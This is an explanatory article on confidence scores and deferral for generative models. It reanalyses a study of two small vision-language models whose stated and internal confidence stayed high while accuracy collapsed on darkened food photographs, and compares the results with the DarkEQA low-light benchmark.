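# Uncertainty estimates from generative models on severely out-of-distribution inputs

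## What an uncertainty estimate is and how to tell whether it carries information

A generative model is a program that learns from a large body of text, images or sound and then produces output of its own. For example, a chatbot continues a conversation, a speech recognizer transcribes a recording, and a vision-language model writes text in reply to an image and text. An uncertainty estimate is a number meant to track how likely one such output is to be right. People mostly want the number for deferral, in which the system answers when the number is high and otherwise passes the question to a person.

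Two kinds of uncertainty estimate can be obtained for a model's answer with little extra computation. Internal confidence is a score that software computes from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model gives when a user asks how sure it is. Both can be useful on ordinary inputs. Their usefulness is doubtful on inputs far from the training data, most of all on a photograph so dark or damaged that almost no evidence for an answer is left. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, reported that accuracy collapsed in severe low light while confidence barely changed. How bad that is depends on which properties one expects of a confidence score, since a score can have some of them without the others.

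### Three ways to get a confidence score

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The decoding software then picks a token. It may take the likeliest one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. For an input $x$, which may include an image, and an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

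$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The procedure runs the same way whatever the input. A black frame produces probabilities that add up to one, just as a sharp photograph does.

The product itself makes a poor confidence score. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that it shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, so a long correct sentence can easily score below a short wrong one. The usual repair is an average over tokens. Ferdous takes the plain mean,

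$$c_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

and other researchers take the geometric mean, which is the product brought back to the scale of a single token:

$$c_{\text{geo}} = \Big( \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \Big)^{1/T} = \exp\Big( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \Big)$$

Kuhn and colleagues remark that the geometric version has worked well in practice but has little theory behind it.

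Neither average is the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the name of a dish takes three tokens. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.4, then gives each of the other two 1.0 because only one dish on the list starts with that token. The product, which is the probability the model gives the whole name, is 0.4, while the geometric mean is 0.74 and the plain mean is 0.80. A deferral system that uses either average would therefore rely on a score about twice the model's probability for the dish, purely because of how the name splits into tokens. Such a score might still sort good answers from bad ones, but reading it as a percentage is harder to justify.

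When a study compares internal with stated confidence and the reply contains both an answer and a confidence number, the average used to measure internal confidence has to stop at the end of the answer. As *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) explains, including the number's digits would mix stated confidence into the internal measure and make the comparison circular.

Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, can be obtained from a model's text output alone. The prompt asks for an answer and a number from 0 to 100, and software divides the number by 100. In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) distinguish between asking for the number in the same turn as the question and asking in a second turn, after the model has answered. The model generates the number as tokens, like the rest of its reply, so experiments are needed to determine whether it is related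 to the model's internal probabilities for the answer. Models sometimes ignore the requested format and give no number, so studies also report a parse rate, the share of replies from which software could extract a number.

The third route is to ask the same question several times with sampling switched on and see whether the answers agree. Counting identical strings would not do, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one answer in two wordings. Semantic entropy, the measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, handles this in three steps:

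1. Sample a number of answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes that judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities within each cluster $c$ and compute the entropy over clusters.

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of France. If the answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 (with natural logarithms). If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings stays at 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33 because two of the answers now mean the same thing.

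A discrete version replaces the probabilities with counts. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it for GPT-4, which did not expose its output probabilities at the time of the experiments. With five samples and base-2 logarithms, the score runs from 0 bits when all five agree to 2.32 bits when all five differ (*Do small language models know what they don't know?*, 2026). High entropy means low confidence, so anyone comparing this score with the other two has to reverse the scale first.

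Sampling requires several generations per question. Farquhar and colleagues intend it to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and say it does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time. For example, a model that replied "pizza" to every black frame would get an entropy of zero, which indicates complete certainty.

### New content and missing evidence

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data, or unlike the data used to check the model's confidence. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) formally defines a shift as a difference between the joint distributions at test time and in training, $P_{\text{test}}(X, C) \neq P_{\text{train}}(X, C)$, where $X$ is the input and $C$ is its correct label.

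*What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) argues that the term "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous enough to mislead, since researchers may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only for one kind. The paper distinguishes four kinds, but most of the literature uses two, covariate shift and semantic shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the relation between input and label stays the same. In semantic shift, new categories appear, such as a dish that is not in the training data. Definitions of semantic shift differ. Wang and colleagues hold the distribution of inputs fixed, whereas *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lets inputs and labels change together, which seems closer to what happens when somebody photographs an unfamiliar dish. The 2021 survey adds that a classifier facing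 a new category should make no prediction, because none of its labels is right.

Darkened, blurred and noisy photographs usually go under covariate shift, and Wang and colleagues use a standard set of corrupted photographs as one of their test cases for it. For mild damage the name fits. For severe damage it hides the main thing. A pizza is still a pizza after the light goes out, so the correct label has not changed, but the pixels no longer settle what it is. Information theory has a simple result for this situation. If $X'$ is a copy of $X$ that someone has darkened and sprinkled with random noise, then

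$$I(C; X') \leq I(C; X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Processing an image cannot add evidence about the label, and as the severity (the graded strength of the damage) goes up, the left-hand side can sink to zero.

An input may be called "out of distribution" because the model lacks the knowledge to interpret it, as with a sharp photograph of an unknown dish, or because the evidence needed to answer is missing from the input, in which case more knowledge would not help. This roughly matches the statistical distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise that more data would not remove. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that this distinction is a modelling convention and depends on the chosen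 model and features. Very dark photographs support their point because they involve both kinds of uncertainty. The answer is missing from the pixels, which is aleatoric, but a model trained on few dark photographs has also had little chance to learn that such pixels are uninformative, which is epistemic. The entropy of the model's predictions cannot separate the two.

The right response to missing evidence is at least easy to state. Take a picture question with four options, where whoever wrote it drew the correct dish and the three wrong ones at random. Before looking at the picture, each option has a 25% chance. Bayes' rule gives the chances after looking:

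$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\, P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(x \mid c')\, P(c')}$$

A black frame is equally likely whichever dish was in front of the camera, so $P(x \mid c)$ is the same for all four options and cancels, which leaves the prior of 25% each. An ideal reasoner who has to answer picks any option, reports 25% confidence, and is right about a quarter of the time. If abstention (declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient) is possible, the reasoner should abstain here. With enough light to see something round and brown, two options might drop out and the other two rise to 50% each. As the severity increases, an ideal reasoner's confidence therefore falls from near 100% towards 25%, and accuracy falls with it.

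On fully black frames, the ideal reasoner reports the same 25% confidence every time, so its confidence cannot distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, and no other reasoner's could either. Failing to separate right from wrong answers on unreadable images is therefore not alone a defect in a model's confidence, but reporting 90% confidence on those images is.

### Level, ranking and transfer

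A confidence signal can therefore succeed in one respect and fail in another, and it helps to have three separate tests.

The level test checks whether average confidence also falls, and by a similar amount, when accuracy falls from one condition to another. *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) calls average confidence a natural but overly optimistic predictor of a model's accuracy, and uses the difference in average confidence between two datasets instead. The size of the fall matters as much as its direction, because a two-point drop in confidence is very little information if accuracy has dropped by fifty points.

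A stricter relative of the level test is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80%, about 80% should be right. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

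Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence. Zero is perfect.

The ranking test asks whether, within one condition, right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its measure is error-detection AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. With $R$ for the set of right answers, $W$ for the set of wrong ones and $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$,

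$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \Big( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no information. Values below 0.5 mean that the wrong answers tend to get the higher confidence.

ECE and AUROC can give opposite verdicts on the same answers. Take 100 answers, of which 90 are right.

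Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so ECE is 0. There are $90 \times 10 = 900$ pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Every pair is a tie and counts as half, so AUROC is $450/900 = 0.5$. The confidence scores are perfectly calibrated as measured by ECE, but they don't help identify which answers are wrong.

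Now suppose the confidence is 0.6 on every right answer and 0.4 on every wrong one. The upper bin holds 90 answers with an accuracy of 1, and the lower bin holds 10 answers with an accuracy of 0, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4 in both. ECE is $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.40$, a very poor score. But AUROC is $900/900 = 1.0$, and a threshold of 0.5 catches every error.

The badly calibrated signal is much better because its calibration is easy to fix. Relabelling 0.6 as 1 and 0.4 as 0 reduces ECE to zero and leaves AUROC unchanged, since AUROC depends only on order. Relabelling a constant cannot make it informative. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a method may be well calibrated yet uninformative, and Ferdous prefers AUROC to ECE for this reason. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 answers in the second case are put into one bin, average confidence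 is 0.58 and accuracy is 0.90, so ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.32 without any change in the answers.

Relabelling the scores correctly, however, requires answers whose correctness is known, collected under the conditions in which the system will run. A deployed system rarely has labelled examples of the damage it will encounter.

That leads to the transfer test. A deployed system typically has one deferral threshold $\tau$, the confidence below which it passes the question to a person. In principle the threshold follows from costs. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as asking a person, answering pays only when the chance of being wrong is below one in ten, which puts $\tau$ at 0.9, provided that the confidence can pass for a probability. In practice engineers tend to tune $\tau$ on clean data. Each possible threshold gives a coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and a risk,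 the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \geq \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[c_i \geq \tau]\, \mathbf{1}[i \in W]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[c_i \geq \tau]}$$

(In conformal prediction, a method that returns sets of answers, "coverage" instead means the share of sets that contain the truth.) Plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it is better. With ties broken at random, the signal with 0.6 and 0.4 in the worked example has zero risk up to 90% coverage, then climbs to 10% at full coverage, for an area of about 0.005. The constant signal has a risk of 10% throughout, for an area of about 0.10. Unlike AUROC, this area also depends on how many answers are wrong, so a dark condition will usually look worse than a clean one even if the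 ranking is equally good in both.

A risk-coverage curve shows what a threshold could achieve if someone chose it specifically for the condition being tested. In the transfer test, Ferdous instead sets the threshold on clean images so that the system answers 90% of them, applies it unchanged to degraded images, and records the coverage, the accuracy among answered questions, and the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly. If the signal is safe, the system answers less often on degraded images, but its answers stay about as accurate as they were on clean ones.

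Four invented signals show how the tests can give different results. Each signal covers 100 clean photographs, of which 95 were answered correctly, and 100 dark ones, of which 40 were answered correctly. The deferral threshold is 0.90.

| Confidence on clean photographs | Confidence on dark photographs | Level | Ranking (AUROC, clean and dark) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on all | 0.40 on all | Passes | Fails (0.5 and 0.5) | Passes, by deferring every dark photograph |
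| 0.92 if right, 0.89 if wrong | 0.92 if right, 0.89 if wrong | Fails: the average falls by less than 0.02 | Passes (1.0 and 1.0) | Passes: only the 40 right answers go out |
| 0.95 if right, 0.60 if wrong | 0.97 if right, 0.94 if wrong | Fails: the average rises | Passes (1.0 and 1.0) | Fails: all 60 wrong answers go out |
| 0.93 on all | 0.93 on all | Fails | Fails (0.5 and 0.5) | Fails: all 60 wrong answers go out |

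The third row is the most worrying. An engineer who checked only AUROC would see a perfect score in both conditions and ship a system that answers every dark photograph, most of them wrongly. Correct answers still get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, but all the scores are higher on dark photographs, so the wrong answers also pass a fixed threshold.

The first row shows why the ranking test has to stay within one condition. Its signal does not separate right answers from wrong ones among either the clean photographs or the dark ones. Yet the AUROC for all 200 answers pooled together is 0.81, because most of the wrong answers are on dark photographs, and all the answers on dark photographs have low confidence. The pooled figure therefore measures the difference in confidence level between the two conditions, not ranking within them. That difference is somewhat useful, but it does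 not mean that the signal can find the errors among dark photographs.

Small samples also make AUROC unreliable. If a model gets 95 of 100 clean photographs right, the AUROC for that condition depends on how just five errors rank by confidence. If the model makes no errors, AUROC is undefined, and the blank in the results table means that the model was accurate, not that its confidence was informative or uninformative.

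## Two small vision-language models in severe low light

Small vision-language models can run on phones and cheap graphics cards, where the photographs they receive are often blurred, compressed or underexposed. Ferdous, an independent researcher, wanted to know whether such a model gives any usable warning when the photograph is bad. An earlier study of commercial models was limited to stated confidence because token probabilities were unavailable. Ferdous therefore chose Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct and Hugging Face's SmolVLM-Instruct, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Each has about two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is very small by current standards.

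The experiment takes about 90 minutes on one free cloud GPU, and the code and individual predictions are public. But the sample is small, and the paper's tables support some of its claims better than others.

### How the experiment worked

Ferdous took 100 photographs from Food101, a collection of pictures of dishes in 101 categories, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. The four options were the dish's correct name and three others drawn at random from the remaining 100 categories, so blind guessing gets 25% right.

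Software then damaged each photograph in six ways that roughly imitate phone camera faults. It compressed the file, blurred the picture sideways, darkened it, overexposed it, tilted it, or shrank it and enlarged it again, each at three severities. For low light, it multiplied the brightness by 0.5, 0.3 or 0.15 and added Gaussian noise, which is random variation in the pixel values. The paper does not give the noise strength. With the clean originals, this makes 19 conditions, so 1,900 answers per model and 3,800 in all. Both models used greedy decoding.

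Ferdous tried three prompts on five photographs to get a stated confidence from Qwen2-VL, and kept the only one that worked. It asks for exactly two lines and shows a finished example, in which the answer is pizza and the confidence is 85. With that prompt, the model gave a readable number all five times. It never did with the other two, returning bare numbers such as 100 for one and bare dish names for the other. The sample number may pull the model's own numbers towards it, and Ferdous concedes that the wording may be partly responsible for how little they vary.

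SmolVLM did worse, giving a confidence number in only one of 15 attempts across three prompts and five photographs. In the others it just named a dish. Ferdous stopped asking it for a confidence number, switched to a minimal prompt with the question and the options, and recorded only its internal confidence. The comparison between stated and internal confidence therefore covers only Qwen2-VL, although the paper's title refers to models in the plural. The two models also answered different prompts, so any difference between their internal scores could come partly from the wording.

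The scoring software takes the text after "Answer:", ignores capitals and punctuation, and looks for an exact match with one of the options. If there is none, it accepts a reply that contains exactly one option's name. A reply that the picture is too dark to tell names no option, so the format leaves no room for abstention, which Ferdous lists as a limitation. The software reads stated confidence from the digits after "Confidence:", and internal confidence is the plain mean over the answer's tokens. Ferdous promises to report the rate of unreadable confidence numbers for each condition, but the results section omits it, so it is unclear how many of the 100 answers each stated-confidence figure covers.

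### Accuracy collapsed while confidence hardly moved

Most of the damage to the images had little effect on the models' performance. The table shows results for clean images and for the worst severity of each kind of damage. It includes average internal confidence only for SmolVLM, because the paper doesn't list it by condition for the other model.

| Condition | Qwen2-VL accuracy | SmolVLM accuracy | SmolVLM mean internal confidence |
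|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.935 |
| JPEG compression, quality 7 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.901 |
| Motion blur | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.908 |
| Glare, brightness ×3.0 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.905 |
| Rotation by 20° | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.935 |
| Shrunk to 15% and enlarged | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.901 |
| Low light, brightness ×0.15 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.838 |

In low light at ×0.15, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 0.770 from the clean condition to 0.22 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.30), which is what blind guessing would produce. Over the same step, its stated confidence fell by only 0.029, to 0.87, and its internal confidence by 0.057. These drops were about 4% and 7% of the drop in accuracy, and both measures fail the level test badly.

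The ranking test also gave poor results in the darkest condition. Internal AUROC for Qwen2-VL was 0.62 (interval 0.48 to 0.75), compared with 0.92 at the next lower severity. For SmolVLM it was 0.54 (interval 0.42 to 0.66). Ferdous concludes that neither signal can be used to decide when to defer in severe low light, and recommends checking the image before it reaches the model.

The ranking failure should be interpreted cautiously, because a model that is guessing leaves little to rank, as with the fully black frames, and because an interval that includes 0.5 does not establish that the AUROC is 0.5. Qwen2-VL's interval is also compatible with 0.75, which would be a modestly useful signal. Its drop in AUROC between ×0.3 and ×0.15 brightness is well supported, because the interval at ×0.3 (0.83 to 0.99) does not overlap the one at ×0.15. SmolVLM's intervals at these two severities overlap,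 so the evidence for a drop is weaker.

The same explanation does not excuse the error in the level of stated confidence. A model that states 87% confidence but is right 22% of the time is badly overconfident, whatever the cause.

### Does averaging over tokens hide the fall?

Ferdous describes internal confidence as a direct reading of the model's distribution. Each token's probability is, but the plain mean of those probabilities can be far above the model's probability for the whole name. If the first of four tokens determines the option, a model that finds four options equally likely still gets a mean of 0.81 (0.25 for the first token and 1.0 for each of the others).

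Averaging over tokens could explain only part of Qwen2-VL's small fall. If the whole change were in the first of four tokens, a fall of 0.057 in the mean would be a fall of 0.23 in that token's probability, which is still far below 0.77. The names would have to be 13 or 14 tokens long for averaging to explain the whole difference, and names like "pho" and "cheese plate" are shorter than that.

The same calculation is less damning for SmolVLM. Its mean internal confidence fell by 0.097, from 0.935 to 0.838, while accuracy fell by 0.55. On four-token names, confidence in the deciding token could have fallen by 0.39, which is most of the 0.55. The token counts are invented, but the published average is clearly a crude measure for the level test. The product of the token probabilities would avoid this problem without extra computation.

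Even average confidence gave some sign of severe low light. SmolVLM's average was 0.838, the lowest of its 19 conditions, and the other 18 ranged from 0.901 to 0.943. Someone monitoring the average over batches of 100 photographs would have noticed a problem with the darkest batch, but not how severe it was, and would have learned little about milder damage. Severe glare and severe compression gave almost the same average confidence (0.905 and 0.901), yet accuracy was 0.74 under glare and 0.89 under compression. The averages also don't show whether confidence on a single dark photograph differs enough from confidence on a clean one to trigger a threshold.

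### Where the errors are

Ferdous's headline finding is that Qwen2-VL's internal confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, while its stated confidence is typically near 0.5. That range excludes the darkest condition. It also excludes glare, where internal AUROC was 0.82, 0.85 and 0.91 at the three severities.

A bigger problem is that there were few errors to detect. Each condition had 100 photographs, so the accuracies convert directly into error counts. Qwen2-VL made 78 errors in the darkest condition and 65 in the other 18 combined, so more than half of its errors came from the one condition where the internal signal broke down. Two conditions had no errors, so AUROC is undefined for them.

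Ferdous calls the difference between the two signals statistically robust in four conditions, because the signals' confidence intervals do not overlap there. These are the clean photographs, the mildest low light, the mildest shrinking and the strongest rotation. Accuracy is 0.99 in each condition, so each comparison depends on where a single wrong answer ranks among 99 right ones.

The intervals look narrow because the bootstrap only reuses the original 100 answers. It samples 100 of them at random, with repeats allowed, computes the AUROC, does this 2,000 times, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. With one error in the data, about 37% of the samples miss it ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$) and have no AUROC. Every other sample contains one or more copies of that error, so the interval reflects only the variation among the right answers, even though the AUROC might have been anything from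 0 to 1 had the model made its one mistake on another photograph. A rough calculation gives a similar interval using only that variation. If 92% of the right answers outrank the one wrong answer, the sampling error on that 92% gives an interval from about 0.87 to 0.97, and the published interval for clean photographs runs from 0.86 to 0.97.

The same caution applies to the stated signal. Its AUROC of 0.39 in mild low light is worse than chance, but it is based on one wrong answer. The two perfect scores under mild compression are too, and Ferdous rightly tells readers not to trust them.

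The paper's own table contains better evidence, which the paper overlooks. In four other conditions, each with five to eight errors, the intervals do not overlap either. The table lists those four conditions and the two with the most errors.

| Condition (Qwen2-VL) | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 30% and enlarged | 5 | 0.60 [0.50, 0.84] | 0.97 [0.94, 1.00] |
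| Motion blur, strongest | 7 | 0.57 [0.50, 0.75] | 0.96 [0.90, 1.00] |
| Shrunk to 15% and enlarged | 8 | 0.50 [0.30, 0.70] | 0.95 [0.88, 1.00] |
| Low light, ×0.3 | 8 | 0.61 [0.43, 0.79] | 0.92 [0.83, 0.99] |
| Glare, ×3.0 | 13 | 0.69 [0.55, 0.83] | 0.91 [0.80, 0.98] |
| Low light, ×0.15 | 78 | 0.68 [0.54, 0.80] | 0.62 [0.48, 0.75] |

The first four rows contain only 28 errors, and some may come from the same photograph under different damage, since every condition reuses the same 100 pictures. But internal confidence ranks answers clearly better than stated confidence in all four rows. The headline claim about Qwen2-VL probably holds for moderately damaged photographs, and these rows are better evidence for it than the four conditions chosen to support it.

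In the last two rows, the conditions with the most errors, the AUROC interval for stated confidence lies wholly above 0.5. This complicates the other half of the claim, that stated confidence carries almost no information about correctness. In the darkest condition, stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the internal signal, and only its interval excludes chance. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so this is no reason to prefer stated confidence in the dark. Ferdous says the internal signal "falls to chance", but that would not be a fair description of stated confidence.

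A confidence signal that barely changes can still have an AUROC of 0.68, as an invented set of numbers that fits both published figures shows. Suppose that in the darkest condition the model only ever states a confidence of 85 or 90. It states 85 for 53 of its 78 wrong answers and 90 for the other 25. It states 85 for 7 of its 22 right answers and 90 for the other 15. The average confidence is then 0.87 and the AUROC is 0.68. The choice between the two numbers carries real information, but it is almost useless for deferral, because a system that answers only at 90 would answer 40 questions and get 25 of them wrong.

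The SmolVLM results support the claim about internal confidence more weakly. The AUROC is above 0.5 in all 19 conditions, but many of the intervals are very wide. Under mild glare, for example, it is 0.63 with an interval from 0.32 to 0.94, and Ferdous calls such results inconclusive. Apart from the darkest condition, only the two stronger glare settings and the strongest compression have more than ten errors. In those three conditions, the AUROC is between 0.67 and 0.77, and the intervals exclude chance. SmolVLM's internal confidence therefore carries some information about its errors, but much less than the paper's title suggests.

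### Why rescaling the confidence made it worse

A common repair for bad calibration is temperature scaling, which stretches or squeezes confidence scores with a single number $T$, the temperature. For one probability $c$, it works on the odds:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \left( \frac{c}{1-c} \right)^{1/T}$$

Scores move towards 0.5 when $T$ is above 1 and away from 0.5 when $T$ is below 1. Ferdous fitted $T$ for Qwen2-VL's stated confidence on a separate set of clean photographs, got $T = 0.5$, and used that value for every condition.

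At $T = 0.5$ the formula squares the odds. The model's stated confidence on clean photographs was about 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. Squaring gives odds of 81 to 1, or a confidence of 0.988. Accuracy on these photographs was 0.99, so the gap between confidence and accuracy almost vanishes, consistent with the reported fall in ECE from 0.090 to 0.002.

In the darkest condition the model stated 0.87 on average:

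$$\frac{0.87}{0.13} \approx 6.7, \qquad 6.7^2 \approx 45, \qquad c' = \frac{45}{46} \approx 0.98$$

Accuracy was 0.22, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was $0.87 - 0.22 = 0.65$ before scaling. It was about 0.76 after scaling, which matches the reported rise in ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

Ferdous argues that rescaling a nearly constant signal cannot recover information it never contained. This is true but does not explain why ECE went up. It went up because the model was slightly underconfident on the clean photographs used for fitting, so the fitted correction raised its confidence. In severe low light the model was already very overconfident, and the same correction raised its confidence further.

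ECE also got worse in four conditions besides the darkest, which the paper's text does not mention: the strongest glare (0.055 to 0.116), low light at ×0.3 (0.039 to 0.067), the strongest motion blur (0.047 to 0.058) and the strongest shrinking (0.036 to 0.069). Scaling moves a stated confidence of 0.90 to about 0.99, which helps only if accuracy is above about 0.94, the point midway between them. All four conditions had accuracies below that, from 0.87 to 0.93, while every condition with an accuracy of 0.95 or more improved.

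Fitting $T$ on dark photographs would have helped only to a limited extent, because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 however large $T$ gets. At best, temperature scaling could lower a constant score of 0.87 to just above 0.5, which leaves an ECE of about 0.28. A formula with a second adjustable parameter could lower the score to 0.22 and bring ECE close to zero, but fitting it would require labelled photographs taken at the same light level.

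None of these repairs would change the ranking. Temperature scaling of a single score is a strictly increasing function, so it preserves the order of any two answers, and every tie, and AUROC depends on nothing else. Stated confidence in the darkest condition has an AUROC of 0.68 before and after scaling. (The argument does not cover a temperature applied to the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary before the average is taken. That changes different answers by different amounts and can reorder them.)

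### How dark is severe?

A photograph darkened to ×0.15 brightness still holds plenty of detail. Stored pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and multiplying them by 0.15 leaves a range from 0 to 38. Someone could brighten the picture and recognize the dish, unless the noise is too strong. Two patches that differed by 40 levels in the original now differ by 6, so noise that typically shifts a pixel by 10 levels would swamp the difference in any single pixel.

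*DarkEQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025; later renamed DarkQA) tests how well vision-language models answer questions about dark rooms, as a household robot might have to at night. It has about 9,400 questions on 3,911 frames from 52 scanned indoor scenes. The questions cover what kind of room it is, whether the room suits some purpose, whether an object is present, what colour something is, and which object is closest. The model picks from a short list of answers.

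Photographers count light in stops, and each stop down halves the light. Park and colleagues darken each frame by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops, which they call levels 1 to 5. The multiplication has to apply to light and not to stored pixel values, because image files store brightness on a curve, roughly light raised to the power $1/2.2$. Their software therefore converts the pixels back to light, darkens them and converts them again:

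$$x' = \left( 2^{-\Delta} \, x^{2.2} \right)^{1/2.2} = 2^{-\Delta/2.2} \, x$$

where $x$ is the stored pixel value and $\Delta$ is the number of stops.

A second version of each frame adds noise. To add it, the software reconstructs what the camera's sensor would have recorded and applies four kinds of error: the random arrival of photons, noise from the readout electronics, faint stripes along the rows, and rounding.

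If Ferdous's low-light setting of ×0.15 multiplies stored pixel values, as ordinary image software does, the formula gives $\Delta = 2.2 \times \log_2(1/0.15) \approx 6.0$ stops, which is level 3. The milder settings of ×0.5 and ×0.3 come to 2.2 and 3.8 stops, close to levels 1 and 2. If the ×0.15 multiplies light instead, it is only 2.7 stops, between levels 1 and 2. Neither paper reports these conversions, which are calculated here.

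The next table shows average accuracies for the six open-weight models in the test, which have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The averages and the pixel multipliers are calculated from the paper's published figures. "Brightened" means that Park and colleagues first passed the dark frame through DarkIR, a neural network that restores low-light images. They tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, only on noisy frames without brightening.

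| Level | Stops | Pixel values × | Dark | Dark, brightened | Dark and noisy | Dark and noisy, brightened | GPT-4o, dark and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 73.0% | | | | 74.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 72.7% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 62.0% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.28 | 72.0% | 71.7% | 65.4% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.15 | 69.0% | 70.9% | 59.9% | 53.9% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.09 | 62.7% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 58.7% | 64.4% |
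| 5 | 9 | 0.06 | 47.8% | 68.9% | 37.4% | 61.5% | 59.3% |

At level 3, the six models lost 4 points on average from darkness alone and 13 from darkness with noise. At what seems to be the same brightness, Qwen2-VL-2B lost 77 points and SmolVLM lost 55. Darkness alone is therefore a poor explanation for the collapse. The small models may be weaker, and telling one dish from another may need finer detail than telling a kitchen from a bedroom.

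The noise may also have been much harsher than in DarkEQA, where the software adds noise before darkening the image, which weakens the noise too. Ferdous describes the low-light setting with the darkening first. If the software worked in that order, the noise kept its full strength. The paper does not give the noise level, so readers would have to check the code for it.

There is direct evidence that the images in Ferdous's darkest condition kept some usable information. SmolVLM got 42% right in that condition, with an interval from 32% to 52%, well above guessing. Ferdous also reports that the same Qwen2-VL model scored 0.60 in a repeat dated one day later, under the same nominal setting. The condition is therefore probably not a strict case of missing evidence, and Qwen2-VL could not use the evidence that remained in the first run. Its stated confidence of 0.87 is just as wrong whether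 or not the evidence was missing, but the remedy may differ, since a better model or a better picture could still recover the answer.

The brightening results show more strongly that the models had been failing on dark frames that contained most of what they needed. Brightening a frame cannot add evidence, so whatever a model can get from the brightened frame was already in the dark one. At level 5 without noise, brightening raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 68.9%, about 4 points below the accuracy on undamaged frames. With noise, it raised accuracy from 37.4% to 61.5%.

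Brightening is an unreliable remedy. On noisy frames it helped at levels 4 and 5 but hurt at levels 1 to 3, with an average loss of 6 points at level 3, which corresponds to Ferdous's darkest setting. Park and colleagues suspect that the restoration network is biased toward certain degrees of darkness. Brightening every dim photograph would make many of them harder for the model to read, so a system would first have to estimate how dark each one is.

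As a text-only baseline, Park and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the questions without any images, to see how well it could answer them from common sense about houses. Some of the vision-language models did worse than this baseline at level 5, and on questions about colour, the models as a group did worse at levels 4 and 5. An ideal reasoner would do at least as well with the image as without it. These models were apparently misled by what they took from the dark images.

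DarkEQA uses only computer-rendered frames with simulated darkness, and acknowledges that real night footage may differ. *EgoNight*, a benchmark of 90 videos and 3,658 questions that includes real recordings, also found that models did substantially worse at night than by day.

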